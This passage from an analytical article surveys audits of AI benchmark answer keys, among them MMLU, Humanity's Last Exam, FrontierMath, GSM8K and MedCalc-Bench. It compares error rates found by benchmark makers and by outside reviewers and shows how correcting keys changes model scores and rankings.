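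| Oh and colleagues | The team's own captions | Volunteers | 111 judgments | 0% false, 19.8% uncertain |
| Oh and colleagues | Three other sets of captions | Volunteers | 106 judgments | 8.5% false, 22.6% uncertain |
| Awal and colleagues | Unfinished items for VisMin | Crowd workers | Items left by an automatic filter | 74% rejected at the first check |
| Neuhaus and Hein | POPE's rule-based labels | Outsiders | Labels for 500 images | 5.5% wrong, 9% ambiguous |
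| *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* | RuleArena's calculated tax answers | Outsiders | 300 answers | 9% wrong |
| Ye and colleagues | MedCalc-Bench labels | Outsiders' model | 1,047 items | 27.3% disputed |
| Ye and colleagues | The most disputed MedCalc-Bench labels | Outside physicians | 50 items | 80% wrong |
| Krumdick and colleagues | GPT-4's answers for MT-Bench | Outsiders | 40 answers | 37.5% wrong or inconsistent |

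### Do makers find fewer errors than outsiders?

Benchmark makers report error rates of 1.4% and 2.2% in their own machine-written reference answers, while outsiders who checked whole answer keys report 5.5% to 37.5%. The makers may be judging their own work too leniently.

Dataset makers do report high error rates when they don't need low ones. Saito and colleagues, who needed false sentences to test error detection, found that 15.0% of sentences were wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues, who were describing training data, reported errors in a fifth of their captions. The low rates come from teams that had to show that an answer key was fit for use.

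This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that finds 20% of its answers wrong will usually fix them before publishing and then report the lower error rate. The outsiders' figures might also be higher for several more ordinary reasons.

#### Harder tasks

Filling in the city for a restaurant search is much easier than working out a clinical score from several paragraphs of medical notes, and this must explain some of the difference between 2.2% and 27.3%. The age of the models also matters. In *HalDec-Bench*, where ten models had the same task, the worst made errors about four times as often as the best. GPT-4, which was involved in both of the highest rates in the outsiders' group, is now an old model.

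Age can't be the full explanation, though, because Jain and colleagues relied partly on GPT-4o-mini and the open model Gemma 3, neither of which was especially strong even when they built the benchmark. POPE's questions are also very easy, and its errors came from human annotations, which better models would not have fixed.

#### Larger units

CaTS-Bench's 1.4% is a rate per claim, while MedCalc-Bench's 27.3% is a rate per item, and a clinical score can depend on many facts. Suppose a score depends on eight facts, errors in those facts are independent, and any error makes the score wrong. A 27.3% error rate per item would then correspond to 3.9% per fact, which is about three times CaTS-Bench's rate rather than about 20 times.

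The calculation makes MedCalc-Bench look somewhat better than it is, because some of its scores have only three or four components, and a question that doesn't suit the patient is faulty however well GPT-4 read the notes. For POPE the unit makes no difference, since each item is a single claim about one object. Its 5.5% is directly comparable to CaTS-Bench's 1.4%, and about four times as high.

#### Stricter ways of checking

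The makers of VoiceAgentBench and CaTS-Bench had people verify existing answers, while Neuhaus and Hein's annotators and the MedCalc-Bench physicians produced their own.

Beck and colleagues measured miss rates of 23% for misplaced numbers and 69% for broken rules. If VoiceAgentBench's annotators missed errors at those rates, its true error rate would be 2.8% or 7.0% instead of 2.2%. The higher figure would match POPE's error rate but still be far below MedCalc-Bench's.

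Benchmark makers sometimes check their captions more strictly than most outside auditors do. *HalDec-Bench*, for example, had its researchers review a sentence whenever one trusted annotator, or any two annotators, called it false, because they knew that people overlook such errors.

#### Suspicious benchmarks

Outsiders tend to pick a benchmark to audit because its scores look odd or because they have already come across a bad answer, and an audit that finds nothing wrong is hard to publish. The MedCalc-Bench team built this kind of selection into its plan by using a cheap first pass to decide whether the expensive later work was worthwhile. A benchmark with 2% of its labels flagged might never have reached the physicians or the public.

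Outside auditors also have something to gain from a high figure. The physicians who judged MedCalc-Bench co-wrote the paper that proposed the new labels, so hiding the labels from them was a sensible precaution.

Selection explains why error rates in published outside audits are high on average, but it doesn't make any individual rate wrong. Whatever led Ye and colleagues to audit MedCalc-Bench, they checked its entire test set, and the problems they found affect everyone who used it.

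#### The same dataset, checked twice

The fairest way to compare makers' checks with outside checks is to look at a dataset that has had both, because the task and the unit are then the same. TACRED is one such dataset, although people wrote its labels. The later outside review found an error rate about three and a half times as high as its makers had found. Selection could still explain some of the gap, since people went back to TACRED after noticing that models kept failing on it. The reviewers may also have applied the labelling rules more strictly.

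One such case can't establish a general correction factor for audits by benchmark makers. If the same factor applied to VoiceAgentBench, its error rate would be nearly 8%. A few people with no connection to the project could check this by writing their own tool calls for 500 of the benchmark's requests before looking at the answer key.

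## What audits have found in evaluation datasets generally

A full review of TACRED, which was labelled by people, found that nearly a quarter of the labels were wrong. An error rate of 1% or 5% in a machine-written answer key is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often people make errors.

In an early large survey, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and sound, then had online workers check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The true rate may be much higher, because the workers saw only flagged labels, and in RVL-CDIP this kind of flagging missed most of the wrong ones.

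Correcting labels could also reverse model rankings. On the mislabelled images, small image classifiers often scored lower than large ones with the original labels but higher with the corrected labels, probably because the large ones had learned some of the labelling mistakes. Mislabelled images were too rare to change the ranking on a whole test set, but a moderately larger share would have changed it.

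### Questions and labels from people

MMLU is a broad benchmark of exam-style multiple-choice questions that students collected from free online sources. Experts reviewed a sample by hand for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) and estimated that 6.49% of the questions contain an error. The rate varies greatly by subject, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Some errors are copying mistakes, such as listing C as the answer when the source gives B. Another is the suggestion that the American army should go to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.

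Non-experts can spot many of the mistakes. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reproduces an MMLU question that asks which biotic (living) factor could affect a population's growth. The answer key gives the destruction of the ozone layer, but the right answer is another of the four options, a sudden fall in the supply of animals for food.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance, two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder, released a check of MMLU on 1 December 2026. They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models gave the same answer on 69 questions where the answer key disagreed with them. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them.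 One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other.

One of the disputed questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. Only net exports fall, but the answer key lists both as falling. The purchase adds to consumer spending, which GDP includes, and to imports, which GDP subtracts, so the two cancel and GDP doesn't change.

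The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of the questions, but unanimous disagreement misses many errors. The earlier expert review corrected 85 keys among these questions, and the 12 models had unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them (40%). If unanimous disagreement finds the same share of all wrong keys, there are about 158 in the 5,406 questions, or 2.9%. This is less than half the older estimate of 6.49%, probably because that estimate also counts ambiguous and otherwise faulty questions.

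Some exams for students have more accurate answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams and rechecked every question that at most one model got right. The recheck found two errors in the keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions.

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) compares the official answer keys of Taiwanese exam questions that appeared more than once. A program flagged conflicting keys in 27 of 31,312 groups of duplicates, but only two of the conflicts were real. In 14 of the others, the exams had reused a question with a different picture, such as a new heart trace, so the answer had rightly changed. Another nine differed only in spacing or punctuation. The low count shows that the keys are consistent, but this check would miss a mistake that an exam board repeated every year.

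Labels from crowd workers can be much worse. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, studied four datasets whose labels record whether a text agrees with its source, such as a summary with its original article. They had four models label 160 random items from each dataset, using four differently worded prompts. Where the models' combined answer contradicted the original label, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing either answer, then discussed their disagreements.

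The original label was wrong for 6.2% of the paraphrases, 8.1% of the fact-checking claims, 16.9% of the summaries and 21.2% of the dialogue replies. For example, one source text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled "inconsistent".

These rates are minimums, since nobody rechecked labels that the models accepted. The paper's percentages imply that the original label was wrong in about 84 of 182 disputed cases, so the models were wrong slightly more often than the labels. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

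Nahum and colleagues also paid crowd workers to label 400 of the items, with three workers on each. The workers' agreement was barely better than chance, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.07. The two researchers had a kappa of 0.49 at first and 0.85 after discussion, although they judged mostly difficult items. The workers had little training and the platform had screened them only lightly, so their labels are close to the worst that human labelling produces.

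### The hardest exams

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit lab that builds AI agents for scientific research, published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*. People and an AI system checked the answers to questions without pictures against the scientific literature and found evidence that directly conflicted with 29% of those answers (±3.7 percentage points).

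The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The exam's makers then ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%, or 25% if disagreement among experts is counted differently. An answer that conflicts with published research isn't necessarily wrong, because papers can be wrong too, but even 18% is far above the usual error rate for MMLU.

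The makers' selection method partly explains this. They accepted only questions that leading models of the time had failed, and a wrong key causes correct answers to be marked as failures. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong keys, and a model answers 90% of the sound ones correctly. It fails 97 of the 970 sound questions. If its answers never match a wrong key, it also fails all 30 faulty ones. The filter keeps these 127 questions, which raises the share with wrong keys from 3% to 24%.

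In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. Outside experts judged the question, answer and explanation separately, and several models tried each question eight times. Internal experts then passed only 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, models generated others, and the internal experts chose a final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain", often because the reviewers lacked the specialist knowledge to settle them.

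Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which is not scored, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. In biology and medicine, 38.2% of the answers that had not passed the first stage were invalid. If about 27% of biology questions passed that stage, as in the exam as a whole, then 28% of all the biology answers were wrong, which is close to FutureHouse's figure.

FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems that take mathematicians hours or days, was reviewed more thoroughly from the start. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. A second review of a random subsample then found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, said in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the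 problems, though people had yet to confirm this.

The final figure was higher still, with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), released on 12 June, corrects 135 of the original 350 problems and removes 12. Errors were no more common among the 50 hardest problems (38%) than among the other 300 (43%), but they were apparently harder to fix, since Epoch AI removed 14% of the hardest problems and less than 2% of the rest.

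The early estimate of 1 in 20 was so low partly because it counted only wrong answers. According to systems-analysis.ru, a reference site, an early second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers (5.7%) and six problems with missing assumptions. Together these make up 23% of the problems, with a 95% interval of 12% to 39%, assuming that no problem is in both groups. Even the top of that interval is below 42%, so the reviewers probably also missed errors. Few reviewers will solve a problem again if it takes days, whereas an AI system can try every one.

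### What counts as a fault

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes an audit of 15 Arabic benchmark sets. Three model judges reviewed the questions that at least one strong model had missed, and the researchers removed a question only if all three judges found it flawed. They removed 5.3% of the 69,168 questions, with rates ranging from 0.6% to 18.2% across the sets. Requiring unanimity helps keep sound questions, but a flawed question also stays if one judge misses the flaw. The judges also never saw questions where every strong model gave the same wrong answer as the key.

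The removed questions, counted together in a single figure of 5.3%, had quite different faults. One answer key gives the number of NATO members as 15, which was correct until Spain joined in 1982. NATO now has 32. A maths solution miscounts the coins in its question, so its answer was never right. A question about Arab culture has three equally plausible options but accepts only one.

*From Small to Large* (2026) counts such faults separately. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 medical questions, choosing its own answer to each before rating the official one, and flagged 136 keys. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined those 136, and 125 flags stood. The sample included all 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Of the keys to these questions, 60 (13.5%) had some fault: 39 were ambiguous or flawed, 15 had an equally good alternative, four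 were wrong, and two were outdated. The error rate for the disputed questions is therefore 13.5% if every fault counts, or 1.3% if only wrong and outdated keys do.

Grading faults can widen the gap further. In the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K, human reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid. Stanford AI Lab also examined the first 100 questions together with models' graded responses from a public leaderboard, and found that about 30 were invalid. In about 28 of those, the grading program had marked right answers wrong. One other question was ambiguous, and one had a wrong answer key.

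A narrow definition of error can also produce a very low error rate. *MisleadQA* (2026) tests how models cope with misleading passages, and two reviewers approved 149 of 150 sampled items (99.3%). They checked whether the passages followed the intended design and assumed the underlying facts were correct, so an item built on a wrong answer from a source dataset could still pass.

Reviewers with the same instructions may still disagree about how many answers are acceptable. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) added options from other questions to make guessing harder. Two Turkish speakers then reviewed 200 questions. One marked 47 as having more than one right answer, while the other marked 31 and left 25 unresolved. Both had university degrees but no special knowledge of the subjects, and someone who doesn't know a subject well may find more options defensible.

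Extra options cause errors in English benchmarks too. MMLU-Pro used a model to help expand MMLU's four answer options to ten. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that the new options could be defensible answers or could leave the key pointing to the wrong letter. JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge other models' responses, then took questions from MMLU-Pro along with their wrong keys. By that point the key had passed through students, a model and two research teams, so its errors are partly human and partly machine-made.

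Even careful experts have to decide what a question means. One HLE question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asks how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. The correction is reasonable for a question about the algorithm, but an engineer who measured a real system might prefer the original answer.

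The table shows the main error rates and what the reviewers looked at. The percentages are shares of the whole dataset unless the table names a sample.

| Benchmark | What reviewers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten test sets (2021) | Labels that an algorithm flagged | At least 3.3% wrong on average |
| MMLU (2024) | A sample of questions | 6.49% with some error |
| MMLU (2026) | Questions that 12 models unanimously disputed | 1.2% with a wrong key |
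| Three statistics exams | Questions that at most one model got right | 2.7% with a wrong key |
| Four sets of consistency labels | Disputed labels in samples of 160 | 6.2% to 21.2% wrong |
| GSM8K | 997 questions | 8.8% invalid |
| Fifteen Arabic sets | Questions that some strong model missed | 5.3% removed |
| HLE, chemistry and biology | Questions without pictures | 29% in conflict with published research |
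| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 42% corrected or removed |

Outside audits of machine-made answer keys found error rates of 5.5% to 37.5%, almost entirely within the range above. The difficulty of the questions and the definition of an error seem to matter at least as much as whether a person or a machine wrote the answers. About 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, which fits this pattern.

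### How corrections change scores

Scores usually rise after a correction, because capable models had been losing points for right answers. On MMLU, correcting the 61 answer keys for which the models' shared answer was right would add 1.1 points to each of the 12 models' scores. The effect on HLE is much larger. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven models, most of them leaders in early 2026. "Repaired questions" are those whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues changed.

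| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
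| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The figures also give a rough estimate of how many questions needed a repair that affects scoring. If only the repaired questions changed, a model's overall gain is its gain on those questions multiplied by their share of the exam. Dividing the overall gain by the gain on repaired questions gives a share of 26% for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. About a quarter of the exam's text-only questions therefore had a fault in the wording or the answer that the reviewers could fix. This estimate excludes any faults among the uncertain questions.

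With a share of 26%, GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the questions that Zhai and colleagues left alone and 52.5% on the ones they repaired. Grok 4.1 scored about 24% and 43%, respectively. The repaired questions were evidently easier, as we would expect if many had been ordinary questions that got into the exam only because their answer keys were wrong.

Part of the rise may reflect bias in the review. The reviewers saw models' attempts and suggested repairs, and in doubtful cases they may have leaned towards answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but four of the other six models gained more than Qwen3-Max, so there is no sign that the revision favoured it.

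Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. If a model gives the right answer with 90% confidence but the key is wrong, it appears to be confidently wrong. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. When the fault was in the question itself, repairing it made every tested model more confident, by 2 to 11 points on average. Low confidence may therefore help auditors find badly worded questions, but it is less likely to reveal clear questions with wrong keys.

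### When corrections change rankings

Revising HLE did not change the order of the seven models, except to break a tie. The gaps between models were often large compared with the differences in how much each gained. Some gaps still shrank considerably. DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.1 points before the revision and 2.4 after it. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. Revising FrontierMath also raised scores and left the ranking much the same.

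Models' scores were much closer together on GSM8K, where the best models missed only a few questions. When scores are this close, invalid questions can decide the ranking. DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second-highest among the models compared after the benchmark was revised. A benchmark with 9% invalid questions can thus be less useful for ranking models than one with 40%, if the models' scores on it are much closer together.

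The way auditors find errors also affects whether correcting them can change the ranking. If every model misses a question, removing it raises all their scores by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The audit in *From Small to Large* included 107 such questions, and removing all the questions with confirmed faults did not change the order of its 12 models. The 61 MMLU corrections also raise all 12 models' scores equally. Correcting a wrong key can reorder models only if some of them match the key and others don't. A search for keys that every model disagrees with misses these errors, including the 51 that the earlier MMLU experts had found.

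Replacing a wrong key has a different effect from removing the question. The medical audit included 94 questions that no model got right but on which at least eight models chose the same answer. The key was faulty for 59 of them, and for 45 the reviewer agreed with the shared answer. Correcting those 45 keys would give points only to the models that chose the shared answer, which could well change the models' ranking.

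When Nahum and colleagues corrected the labels in their four datasets, the models' ranks changed greatly. They measured how well each model separated consistent texts from inconsistent ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3rd to 1st |
| PaLM 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 6th to 3rd |
| DeBERTa-v3, after extra training on a related task | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1st to 2nd |
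| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2nd to 8th |

The two versions of DeBERTa, a small model, had trained on other items from the same datasets, with the original labels. They had probably learned some of the labelling mistakes and scored points for repeating them. The seven general-purpose models, which had not trained on these labels for the experiment, all improved. Much of the larger models' apparent weakness was therefore due to labelling errors.

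The size of the change is less certain, because the correction could only move labels towards the models' answers. The researchers rechecked a label only if it contradicted the combined answer of a group of models that included GPT-4 and PaLM 2, so they missed any labelling mistake the group repeated. But GPT-4o was not in the group, and its score rose from 0.81 to 0.91, as much as PaLM 2's did, so most of the improvement is probably real.

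A similar problem arises whenever researchers review only some models' wrong answers. *The Shared Word* (2026) describes a set of Dutch puzzles in which the solver looks for one word that fits three clues. While sorting a few models' errors, the researchers found words that fitted all three clues but were missing from the answer key. Adding only those words would have favoured the models whose errors they had read. The 18,866 different wrong answers were too many to check, so the researchers reviewed every answer that had come up at least six times and rescored all the models. Common answers were therefore checked whichever model gave them, but an unusual valid word from a single model could still be marked wrong.

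Models' agreement is also weaker evidence against a key when the questions are hard. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 29% of the questions in MedXpertQA, a very difficult medical benchmark, and 79% of those unanimous answers contradicted the key. If the key were wrong every time, at least 23% of the benchmark would be wrong. In most of these cases, it is more likely that the models made the same mistake, and changing the keys to match would reward those mistakes.
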